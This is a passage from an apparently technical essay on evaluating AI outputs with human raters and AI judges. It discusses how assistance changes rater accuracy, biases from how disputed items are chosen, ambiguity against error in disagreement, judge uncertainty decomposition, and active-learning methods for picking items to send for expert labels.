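In a later wave of experiments, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, cut accuracy to 70.0%. Routing these sentences to people still helped, because unassisted raters remained more accurate on them than the AI. Overall accuracy with routing was 90.3% with an unassisted majority vote, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

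The formula suggests that better raters get less from the same assistance because they make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct and have more right answers to give up. If the improvement from 67.3% to 74.1% were split evenly between sentences where the AI was right and sentences where it was wrong, only the AI would be right on about 14% of the sentences and only the human on about 28%. If raters still responded to the AI at the same rates ($\alpha$ of 0.51 and $\beta$ of 0.27), the earlier gain of 2.5 points would become a very small loss.

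Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters with this bonus were 67.1% accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those without it. But among raters with the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who were unassisted.

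### Arguments for both answers

A rater who sees arguments for only one answer may look for reasons to accept it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested whether arguments for both answers would help. The study gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone and then discussed each question with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for each answer. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

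People who saw both arguments ended with 73% accuracy, and the others with 69%. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved in a preregistered test, and neither beat the model's 75%. The longer preprint, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), also reports an exploratory analysis split by whether the model was right. Where it was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not ($p < 0.001$). They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, with the odds they gave it rising about threefold on average during the discussion, compared with fivefold in the other group.

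This fits the idea that arguments for both sides reduce $\beta$, perhaps while losing some $\alpha$. The evidence is thin because each participant had only one question on which the model was wrong, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. The published version describes the whole experiment as preliminary and omits this result. The group that read both arguments also did worse on a score that penalises confident mistakes, so their probabilities became less reliable even where their answers did not.

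The label "model wrong" was also imperfect. Participants got 72 of the 192 questions with this label right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model gave the correct answer during the discussion, although it had given the wrong one beforehand, and the participants may have just agreed with it. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways.

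The main experiment in the published version tested a different kind of help. It gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers and time to research them online. Half also received questions from the model to guide their research. This guidance brought no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

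Assistance can produce a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$ without anyone evaluating the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who could chat with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy helps only while people know the answers to some questions the model gets wrong.

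### How the choice of subset can create an effect

Someone studying how assistance affects disputed items has to decide which ratings to use to identify them. The ratings that people gave after seeing the AI's verdict may be the only ones available. The worked example with $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\beta = 0.55$, where assistance leaves overall accuracy unchanged, shows the effect of using those ratings.

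| | Share of batch, unassisted | Rater right, unassisted | Share of batch, assisted | Rater right, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed items | 27.2% | 35% | 16.6% | 26% |
| Agreed items | 72.8% | 97% | 83.4% | 91% |
| All items | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Assistance seems to have made raters less accurate on both disputed and agreed items, even though their overall accuracy stayed the same. This is possible because assistance changed which items were in each group. Whenever a rater switched to the AI's answer, the item moved from the disputed group to the agreed group. Before switching, raters had been right on half of these items, which was better than their record on the items that stayed disputed, so removing them lowered accuracy in the disputed group. After switching, raters were still right on half, which was worse than their record on the items already in the agreed group,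 so adding them lowered accuracy there too. *Causal Inference* (2017) describes the general problem that adjusting for something the treatment affects will usually bias the estimate of the treatment's effect.

There is also evidence for Dietz's warning that disputes become rarer when raters see the AI's answer. When annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) saw GPT-4's suggested labels, the overlap between their labels and GPT-4's rose by about 40% or more at the usual voting threshold. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court, where a judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with the formula from 30.1% of cases to 24.5% but did not change the judge's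 error rate, so a developer who tracked only the size of the disputed subset would have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

So the subset should come from unassisted ratings, but those can also create a false effect if they are noisy. For example, raters might label 1,000 items twice without help and get 800 right each time. In the second round, by chance, they correct 40% of their earlier mistakes and get 10% of the items they had right wrong. Their accuracy rises from 35% to 58% on the 272 items that were disputed in the first round, and falls from 97% to 88% on the 728 agreed items. If the developer had shown them the AI's verdicts before the second round, the verdicts would seem to have helped on disputed items and hurt on agreed ones.

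This is regression to the mean, which affects any noisy measurement. The disputed group contains unusually many items on which raters happened to slip, and most people don't slip on the same item twice. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) uses blood pressure as an example. Given the noise in its data, people whose first reading is 10 points above average would have a second reading about 3 points lower, even without treatment.

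Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found this pattern in a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of extra instructions. The benchmark runs each task at most three times per condition. Where an agent had passed every run without skills, its score fell with them in 66 of 259 cases. Where it had failed every run, its score rose in 365 of 823. These changes don't by themselves show that skills hurt on easy tasks and help on hard ones, because a perfect score can only stay the same or fall, and a score of zero can only stay the same or rise. A rule that used the score without skills to decide when to load them appeared to add 2 to 3 points, but there was no significant gain on runs it had not used to decide. The rule also appeared to add 4 to 7 points after Zhang and Long shuffled the labels showing which runs had used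 skills, which removes any real effect.

The splits in the DeepMind study mostly avoid both problems, because they depend on the AI's verdicts and confidence, which the researchers had before the assisted ratings began. Studies that compare a person's first and second answers are more exposed to these problems. In the colonoscopy data, the two diagnoses were two weeks apart, so both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ include the doctors' own inconsistency. This inconsistency matters less when people revise their answers immediately, as in the student drop-out study.

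A developer can avoid both problems by using three sets of human ratings. The developer uses unassisted ratings from one group to identify the disputed items, then keeps that list fixed. Two new groups rate those items, one with assistance and one without. Regression to the mean affects both new groups equally, so comparing them cancels its effect.

Comparing old and new labels does not show how much a change in procedure affected them, even if the original raters worked independently. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo labelled short texts for signs of who was speaking, such as a parent or a vegetarian, before anyone considered a model's labels. The researchers then chose about twice as many disputed texts as agreed ones for relabelling under revised guidelines, and used the agreement between old and new labels to measure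 how much the guidelines had changed. For the labels "male" and "female", kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. A difference that large is unlikely to be only noise, but because the sample contained so many disputed texts, some of these labels would have changed under the old guidelines too. To measure how many, a second group would have had to relabel the same texts with the old guidelines.

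## Three causes of disagreement: error, ambiguity and different standards

The estimate that 100 expert labels on disputed items would correct about 35 mistakes by the AI judge depends on every item having one right answer. If a quarter of the disputed items had two acceptable labels and the rest behaved as before, the same 100 labels would correct only about 26. The expert would use 25 of the labels on items where neither the rater nor the judge was wrong.

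A rater and a judge can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the item or the instructions can be read in two ways, or because they apply different standards. An expert label is the right remedy only when the cause is a mistake.

### Three invented items

A chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. The human rater marks the sentence accurate and the AI judge marks it inaccurate. The tower opened in 1889, and the rater had misread a page that gave 1887 as the year construction began. Anyone who checks will reach the same answer, so the developer should correct the label.

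The dispute would be of a different kind if the chatbot had written that the tower "was built in 1887". Two raters who knew all the dates could still disagree, since one could accept the sentence because construction began that year and the other could reject it because construction ended two years later. So even a factual item may have no single right label.

In the second item, the developer's policy is to flag replies that "could help someone cause harm". A user asks how lock picking works, and the chatbot explains the mechanism without giving steps for any particular lock. The judge flags the reply and the rater doesn't. Neither has missed anything in the reply, but they differ over how much help counts, which the policy leaves open. This makes the policy vague as defined in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024), which calls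 a task vague when it doesn't show where to draw the line, and ambiguous when it gives too little information to settle on one interpretation.

An expert could label the lock-picking reply, but that would add a third opinion about one item. A clearer policy, such as flagging only steps for opening a named model of lock, would settle this reply and many similar ones. It would still have borderline cases, such as steps that work on most cheap padlocks. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that the written rubrics developers give to AI judges can likewise remove ambiguity and still leave concepts with unclear boundaries.

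The third item is a choice between two replies to a user who wants feedback on a short story. One reply bluntly tells the user to start again, and the other begins gently with what works. The rater picks the gentle reply and the judge picks the blunt one. An instruction to prefer blunt replies would settle the dispute by imposing some people's taste on everyone else. It is better to ask more people and record the split, for example that 60 of 100 preferred the gentle reply. The developer could then let users choose a tone.

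The judge's own preference shouldn't count towards that split, because the advice is for people. The judge can be right or wrong only about how people divide. A judge that predicts a 60–40 split is accurate here, although any single answer it gives will differ from the answers of at least 40% of people.

Vague instructions and different standards can be hard to tell apart, and the second item may involve both. People who think a clear policy is too strict can still apply it correctly, so a developer can ask separately whether a reply breaks the policy and whether the policy should forbid it. Disagreement on the second question is about standards, and rewriting the policy will not remove it.

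### How much of the disagreement is ambiguity

The disputed items in a real batch aren't labelled by cause. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that the usual reasoning is circular, because people take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Other evidence can help avoid this circularity. For example, Gruber and colleagues describe earlier work in which annotators explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations are valid. If nobody can defend a label, including the person who gave it, the label is probably a mistake.

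Nakamura and colleagues argue that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement between humans and AI, because models differed from a coder more often on texts that divided the other two coders. In the seven studies with better human agreement, models differed from the coder on 34% of these texts, compared with 11% of texts on which the other two coders agreed. In the other seven studies, the rates were 35% and 19%. The 165 crowd workers the researchers recruited were also more divided on the texts that split the three coders.

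But most disputes can still fall on texts that don't divide people, because those texts are much more common. In the seven better studies, two coders agreed on 87% of texts on average. Multiplying the shares of agreement and disagreement by the rates above gives about 9.6% of cases as disputes in which the other two coders agreed, and about 4.4% as disputes in which they did not. So roughly two-thirds of the AI-human disputes were on texts that the other two coders read the same way. In the less reliable studies, the share was a little over 60%. These are rough figures, calculated from averages over studies.

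Many of these disputes may be the coder's mistakes rather than the model's. The agreement figures imply that when two coders agreed, the third disagreed with them about 7% of the time. A model that always gave the same label as the two would therefore have disagreed with the third on about 7% of these texts, not far below the 11% observed.

Even when a text divides people, ambiguity may not be the cause. Several careful readers can independently mislabel a long, confusing text that has one correct label. Changing the instructions is a better test of ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one of the 14 tasks, which concerned references to an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. The coders and models then classified the same texts again. Krippendorff's alpha among the three humans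 rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the humans.

The rise among the humans is hard to interpret because the coders were the study's authors, who had written the new instructions and knew what they meant by them. The models had only the text, so their improvement is better evidence that unclear instructions had caused many of the disputes. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised instructions, so a rubric clearer to people may be harder for a weak judge to follow.

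*CulturalRiddles* reports similar evidence from riddles whose writers aimed for a single exact answer. Two native speakers and two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, independently scored 4,018 answers. Where the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed, which works out to about 3%. Disagreement between AI judges is thus a good sign that people will find an answer hard to score, although this doesn't directly measure disagreement between a person and a judge.

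The native speakers agreed with each other on the remaining 73%, so one of the two judges must have differed from both of them. Most disagreements between the judges therefore look like a mistake by one judge. A common mistake was to reject a correct answer that differed from the reference, such as another accepted name for the same game. Individual judges rejected 25–29% of these answers, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. A label from someone who knows the culture is valuable in such cases.

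The same native speakers agreed much less on the type of answer than on whether it was correct. Their kappa was 0.80 for correctness but 0.41 for the 13 answer types, even with partial credit for near matches. The guidelines did not clearly distinguish between types such as "hallucinated" and "right category, wrong entity". For a riddle about "the German 9/11", which refers to 9 November, two answers naming the attacks of 11 September 2001 received different types. A developer who saw many disputes about answer types would do better to rewrite the guidelines than to buy expert labels.

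*Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of whether language models can identify what an automated checker can verify, suggests another way to distinguish ambiguity from error. A truly ambiguous question should leave all the models uncertain, but they gave confident, opposite answers, and the same model sometimes reversed its answer when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. The reversals are good evidence of unreliability. The confident disagreement is weaker evidence, because a reader who notices only one of two possible readings has no reason to feel unsure, and people with opposite tastes in feedback may both be confident.

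### What a forced single rating hides

A rater who thinks two labels are reasonable usually has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters label the lock-picking reply harmful and 40 label it harmless. All 100 might be sure of their answers, which would mean they really are divided. Or 20 might be sure that it is harmful, while the other 80 think both labels are reasonable and half of them happen to choose "harmful". Both cases produce the same counts, but in the second, most raters' views point to a problem with the policy. Collecting more forced choices would not show which case is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the task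 has a separate option for each of them. In a yes/no task, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

Forced choice can also create disputes. A rater and a judge may both accept either label for a borderline reply, but when they have to choose one, the rater passes the reply and the judge flags it. They will then disagree on every such reply, even though they assess it the same way. With response sets, which let them select every label they find acceptable, both would select the same two labels and the item would no longer be disputed.

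These habits can affect which judge a developer chooses. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

Some of this evidence depends on assumptions, because the original raters often gave only forced choices. In a case study on toxic comments with five judges, the dataset didn't show how often someone who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to assume a rate, and the best choice of judge depended on it. If the rate was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice under both methods. At 30%, Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 0.55, against 0.84 for Mistral Small.

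Researchers can also hide indeterminacy after the rating is finished. The benchmark *DRIP-R* (2026) tests AI models on retail cases where the store's policy is ambiguous. Adjudication left about 75% of its annotators' disagreements without an explicit resolution, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores in those cases. A judge that gave the lower score would count as wrong, even if both scores were defensible. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, raters could mark a sentence "disputed" or "unsupported", but Jain and colleagues counted both as "inaccurate". A developer who keeps the original labels can at least see which sentences raters considered disputed.

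Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some items remain ambiguous. If 100 of 1,000 replies are clearly harmful and another 50 could reasonably get either label, the harmful share is between 10% and 15%. They advise treating an item as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative label can't be ruled out. At worst, this makes the range wider than necessary, whereas missing an ambiguous item can make it too narrow.

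### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

An AI judge can be unsure about an item because it can't predict what experts would say, or because it correctly predicts that they would be divided. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty. *Reducible uncertainty*, usually called "epistemic", is uncertainty about how experts divide, which more expert labels remove. *Irreducible uncertainty*, usually called "aleatoric", comes from the division itself and remains however many labels the developer collects.

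The method has four steps.

1. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide on the item. It might predict that half would label a reply harmful and half harmless. Call this prediction $\hat q$.
2. A regression on the labels already collected estimates how far to trust the prediction. Trust, $\lambda$, is measured in labels, so $\lambda = 4$ means that the prediction counts as much as four expert labels. The regression can use the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to items that already have labels.
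3. The labels in hand update the prediction. With $n$ labels, and $c$ the number for each answer, the new estimate is

$$m = \frac{\lambda \hat q + c}{\lambda + n}.$$

A 50–50 prediction with a trust of 4 counts as two votes for each answer. If five experts say "harmful" and one says "harmless", the totals are 7 and 3, so the estimate becomes 70–30.

4. The uncertainty in this estimate splits into two parts. Lail measures it by entropy, $H$, which for two labels runs from 0 bits when one answer is certain to 1 bit for an even split:

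$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y; p).$$

Here $p$ is the true split among the experts, which nobody observes. The first term, the irreducible part, is the expected entropy of $p$ given the labels already collected. The second, the reducible part, is how much one more label, $y$, is expected to reveal about $p$.

The following three replies all have a trust of 4.

| | Judge's prediction | Labels in hand | Total (bits) | Irreducible | Reducible |
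|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 50–50 | none | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Reply B | 50–50 | 5 harmful, 5 harmless | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Reply C | 80–20 | none | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Replies A and B have the same total uncertainty, but a new label on A would reveal about three times as much as one on B, because ten experts have already labelled B and disagreed. A developer who ranked replies by total uncertainty would also send B to an expert before C, although a label on C would reveal nearly three times as much as one on B.

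More labels can't reduce the irreducible part, but a clearer policy might reduce it a great deal, as the revised instructions did in the study by Nakamura and colleagues. The irreducible part also includes experts' own slips, which Lail's model doesn't separate from real differences between experts. Careless labelling, a vague policy and opposed values can all produce the same even split. A developer can therefore use the method to decide whether another label is worth buying, but not to identify which of the three causes is behind a dispute. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the experts share, because it treats their labels as the truth.

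### Testing the method on dice and sentence pairs

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as the judge, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would divide among the three sides. A quarter of the descriptions gave no information about the bias, and the others ranged from a vague hint to nearly complete information. Between 0 and 10 actual rolls of each die served as the available labels. Knowing the biases, Lail could calculate the true division and the error in each estimate.

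The two parts worked as intended. The reducible part had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true division, while the irreducible part had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the division. The judge's stated confidence was not a useful guide to its error. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was nearly complete and the judge's error was close to zero.

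The dice test was easier than a real task in one respect, because the regression was given how informative each description was. The test also couldn't show whether the method picks better items for labelling. The judge predicted an even split whenever it had no information, so total uncertainty was also a fairly good guide to its error, with a correlation of 0.57.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each of 3,113 sentence pairs in the same way as in MNLI. Lail gave the method between 0 and 10 of those labels for each pair, and each rule then chose a tenth of the pairs for further labels. Lail used a separate half of the labels to measure error, which is the distance between the estimated and actual divisions of labels, summed over the chosen pairs.

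| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most reducible uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels in hand | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing by reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. The figures were 15.0 and 8.2, a difference of 6.8 with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 11.9. But Lail had planned to test a slightly different version of the rule. That version removed 12.7, and its advantage over total uncertainty was not statistically clear. The 15.0 is the best of several results, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat.

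The simple rule of taking the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the full method, because the regression gave nearly every prediction the same trust, equivalent to about five labels. Reducible uncertainty therefore varied mostly with the number of labels. In many batches of AI outputs, every item has exactly one human label. The simple rule could not rank these items, and the full method would have to rely mainly on differences in trust, which this test barely examined. Lail says that no public dataset allows a proper comparison.

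Neither test selected items by whether a human and an AI disagreed, but both suggest that a developer should treat disputed items differently according to how many people have already labelled them. When an AI judge disagrees with a single rater, an expert label may be worth getting. If ten careful raters have already split evenly, an eleventh label will add little, and the developer should look at the instructions or record the split.

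### Whether to make people more accurate

On questions of value, it is less clear what would make an expert label accurate. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people will always need to be consulted about values, because humans are by definition more accurate than AI about what humans value. In a comment on a forum post about the DeepMind study, Charlie Steiner objected that this works for easy questions but not for hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and on reflection may reject their own answer, perhaps even in favour of an AI's.

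Sophie Bridgers replied that people can be wrong about their own values when they are rushed or lack expertise. Her claim was only that a value has to be held by someone, so an action that nobody would endorse under the best conditions can't be aligned with human values. She suggested improving the conditions under which people judge through deliberation, a wider range of cultural backgrounds, and AI help with spotting inconsistencies. For example, people could answer a series of questions, an AI could turn the answers into a draft set of principles, and the people and the AI could then challenge each other.

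Steiner summarised this as "If humans are inaccurate, let's strive to make them more accurate" and thought it would fail. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on accidents such as what they have read or how someone framed an argument. Snap judgements might also be an important part of what people value rather than a flaw to remove. Steiner wanted AI systems to learn values in a way that tolerates inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee would decide and use that prediction instead of holding a meeting. Steiner thought this would be safer in one way, because a real committee is easier to manipulate.

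Bridgers and colleagues clearly have the better approach for the Eiffel Tower sentence. The date is the same whoever checks it, and raters in the DeepMind study were more accurate when they were shown evidence, at least at first. Steiner's objection is much stronger when the choice is between blunt and gentle advice. Longer deliberation might change which reply people prefer, but the later preference isn't obviously more accurate.

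Checking whether a predicted committee is right requires at least some real human verdicts. The ChaosNLI test was a small check of this kind, in which the judge predicted how 100 people would divide. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.458 on a scale from 0 to 2, while two random halves of the human labels differed by only 0.158. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90 out of 100. This was one model with one style of prompt, and later models may do better. But a developer who relied on those predictions would have been badly misled about how people divide, and would have found out only by asking many people about the same items.

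## Choosing items for expert labels by disagreement

Premise 2 is that an expert label is more useful on a disputed item than on other items. The arithmetic so far supports this because disputed items contain more mistakes to correct. Research on active learning, in which a learning system chooses which items people should label, suggests that a label on a disputed item can also reveal the right labels of items that no expert has read. But this second benefit depends on assumptions that mostly fail when one of the two disagreeing parties is a human rater.

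### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee* (1992), proposed keeping a committee of several models that all fit the labels collected so far. The developer looks for an unlabelled item that splits the committee in half and asks an expert to label it. Half of the models will be wrong whichever label the expert gives, so the developer discards those, trains a new committee on the enlarged set of labels, and repeats.

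Suppose a developer wants to flag chatbot replies that explain lock picking in too much detail. Each reply has a detail score between 0 and 1, and all scores are equally common. Experts flag every reply that scores above 0.6. The developer doesn't know this threshold, so at the start any threshold from 0 to 1 is a possible model.

The developer first asks the expert about a reply at 0.5. The expert passes it, which rules out every threshold below 0.5. The expert then flags a reply at 0.75 and another at 0.625, so the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.625. Each label halves the remaining range, as in a binary search. After the first label, labeling a reply at 0.2 would add no information, because every remaining threshold would pass it.

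Suppose the developer stops and picks one of the remaining thresholds at random. On average it will misclassify a share of replies equal to a third of the width of the remaining range, which is below 0.1% after nine labels. If the developer had asked about random replies instead, the average error after $P$ labels would be

$$\frac{2}{3(P+2)},$$

and getting it down to 0.1% would take about 665 labels. Random labelling slows down because fewer and fewer replies fall inside the remaining range. After 100 random labels, the range is about 2% of its original width on average, so 98 of the next 100 replies would teach the developer nothing.

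Two committee members are enough for most of this gain. Seung and colleagues measure a label's value in bits. One bit is the most a yes/no answer can give, and it corresponds to halving the range. If the developer draws two of the remaining thresholds at random and asks about a reply between them, the label gives about 0.82 bits on average, however narrow the range has become. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that the error falls exponentially whenever a two-member committee's gain per label stays above a fixed minimum.

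The replies to ask about become harder to find as the error falls. Once it is down to 0.1%, two of the remaining thresholds differ on only about one reply in 1,000. Checking 1,000 replies is cheap if both committee members are small models, but not if one is a paid person.

### The region of disagreement

The *region of disagreement* is the set of items on which at least two surviving models differ. In the example, after three labels, it contains the replies between 0.5 and 0.625. A simpler method than query by committee is to go through the items in any order and ask for a label only inside this region. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) explains why labels outside it aren't needed if the experts' labels contain no errors and one of the models is correct. Outside the region, all the surviving models agree, and the correct model is among them, so their answer must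 be right.

How much labour this saves depends on how fast the region shrinks, which the *disagreement coefficient* measures. Let $h^*$ be the correct model, and let $B(h^*, r)$ be all the models that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of items. Write $\mathrm{DIS}$ for the region of disagreement of a set of models. The coefficient is

$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r)))}{r},$$

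the largest ratio between the size of the region and the error of the models that produce it. The thresholds that differ from 0.6 on at most 1% of replies lie between 0.59 and 0.61. Together they disagree about 2% of replies, so $\theta$ is 2.

The coefficient can be much larger. Suppose the experts flag only replies inside a band between two unknown values $a$ and $b$. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gives the coefficient for this case as the larger of 4 and $1/(b-a)$, so it is 100 if the band contains 1% of replies. Until an expert happens to label a reply inside the band, a narrow band could be almost anywhere, and nearly every reply remains in dispute. A rare kind of harmful output is likely to behave the same way. Disagreement among models is little help in finding the first example, though it helps to find the boundaries once the developer has one.

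Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, a set of university lecture notes, derive the savings from the coefficient as follows.

1. The correct model always survives, so all the errors of the other surviving models are inside the region of disagreement.
2. By the definition of $\theta$, the region is at most $\theta$ times as large as the error rate of the worst surviving model.
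3. The developer collects $2\theta \ln(|H|/\delta)$ labels on random items from the region, where $|H|$ is the number of models at the start and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With that many labels, any model that still survives is wrong on at most $1/(2\theta)$ of the region.
4. Multiplying $\theta$ by $1/(2\theta)$ gives one half, so the worst surviving model now has at most half the error rate it had before.

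With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, each halving takes about 40 labels. Ten halvings reduce the error to 0.1% and take about 400 labels, or nearly 500 if the 5% has to cover all ten rounds together. Random labelling needs about 9,900 labels for the same guarantee. Both figures are worst-case guarantees and far above what the example needs, but the difference between them grows quickly as the developer asks for more accuracy.

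### Why wrong labels reduce the savings

Suppose the expert wrongly flags the first reply, at 0.5. The developer then rules out every threshold above 0.5, including the correct one. Every later label is "pass", and the range narrows toward 0.5, so the final rule wrongly flags a tenth of all replies. An expert who is wrong one time in ten has a 61% chance of making at least one mistake in nine labels. Mistakes late in the search do less damage, but the method cannot undo any of them. With 665 random labels, the developer could instead choose the threshold that contradicts the fewest labels.

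Choosing items by disagreement also selects those that experts are most likely to label wrongly. Most of the chosen items are near the boundary between two labels, where experts are least reliable.

More careful methods discard a model only after enough labels have counted against it, which costs extra labels. Let $\nu$ be the error rate of the best available model, which noisy labels keep above zero, and let $\varepsilon$ be the further error that the developer will accept. Let $d$ be a measure of how complicated the models are, equal to 1 for thresholds. Jamieson and colleagues give bounds for both methods. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, random labelling needs about $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels and the disagreement-based method needs about $\theta d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$. The saving is therefore a factor of about

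$$\frac{1}{\theta\nu}.$$

With $\theta = 2$, that is fivefold at a noise rate of 10% and less than twofold at 30%, no matter how much accuracy the developer wants. Without noise, it would grow without limit as the desired accuracy increased.

Hanneke proved that larger savings are possible when the noise is mild, for example when the right label is more common than the wrong one by a clear margin on every item. Asking several experts is then enough to find the right label for any item. But where experts are divided, more labels can't remove what Lail calls irreducible uncertainty. Hanneke also describes many successful applications of active learning in practice and just as many in which it brought no benefit, including some where it did worse than random labelling.

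### When one committee member is a human rater

The committee theory does not apply directly to a human rater and an AI judge, partly because human ratings cost money. In the worked example with independent errors, 27.2% of items are disputed, so finding 100 of them takes about 368 ordinary ratings. Expert labels on those 100 items would correct as many of the AI's mistakes as about 294 expert labels on random items. The ratings are worth buying for this purpose only if 368 of them cost less than the 194 expert labels they save, so each rating must cost less than about 53% of an expert label. If the human label is a majority of five or six ratings, as in the DeepMind study, each rating must cost less than about a tenth of an expert label. A developer who already has the ratings for other reasons can ignore this cost.

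The developer also can't eliminate a rater or an AI judge after one mistake, as they could a hypothesis. If a threshold of 0.4 is wrong about one reply, the developer can discard it along with everything it implied about other replies. But a rater who gets the Eiffel Tower's opening date wrong may be right about the next hundred sentences, and so may an AI judge. An expert label on a disputed item therefore corrects that item, but by itself provides little information about any other. Because the rater and the judge can both be wrong, their agreement doesn't prove that the labels outside the disagreement subset are correct.

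Premise 2 therefore rests mainly on the larger number of mistakes among disputed items. A developer can recover some of the further benefit by reusing expert labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method for labelling pairs of answers for training. For each new pair, the method finds similar human-labelled pairs and puts them in the AI judges' prompts as examples, so one human label can affect the AI's verdict on many similar items.

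### Predicted disagreement

A developer can avoid paying for a rating on every item by predicting which items will be disputed, usually from the judge's confidence or from features of the item. Two systems from 2024 do this.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and abstain when people would probably disagree with the choice. They estimated the chance of disagreement using "simulated annotators". They showed the judge a few comparisons with one real annotator's choices, then asked it about a new comparison. They repeated this with examples from up to five annotators and averaged the results. If the judge's answer changed depending on whose choices it was shown, its confidence was low.

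They compared this with simpler measures on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. The table shows how well each measure separated the comparisons where GPT-4 Turbo matched the human majority from those where it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence score | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's stated confidence | 0.550 | 0.548 |
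| The probability it gave its answer | 0.642 | 0.731 |
| Examples with random choices | 0.705 | 0.734 |
| Examples with real annotators' choices | 0.723 | 0.755 |

On AlpacaEval, examples with random choices produced more than three-quarters of the improvement over the judge's own probability. Much of the benefit there seems to come from asking the same question with varied prompts, not from imitating particular people. On TL;DR, the real choices mattered more.

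The second part of the method sets the confidence threshold, using a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled (Jung and colleagues mostly used 500). Suppose the developer wants at least 90% agreement. The developer starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the judge disagreed with people on comparisons above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% confidence. If the judge disagreed on 12 of 200 comparisons, the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the developer can try a lower threshold. If it disagreed on 15 of 200, the upper limit is about 10.5%, even though the observed rate is only 7.5%, and the developer goes back to the last threshold that passed.

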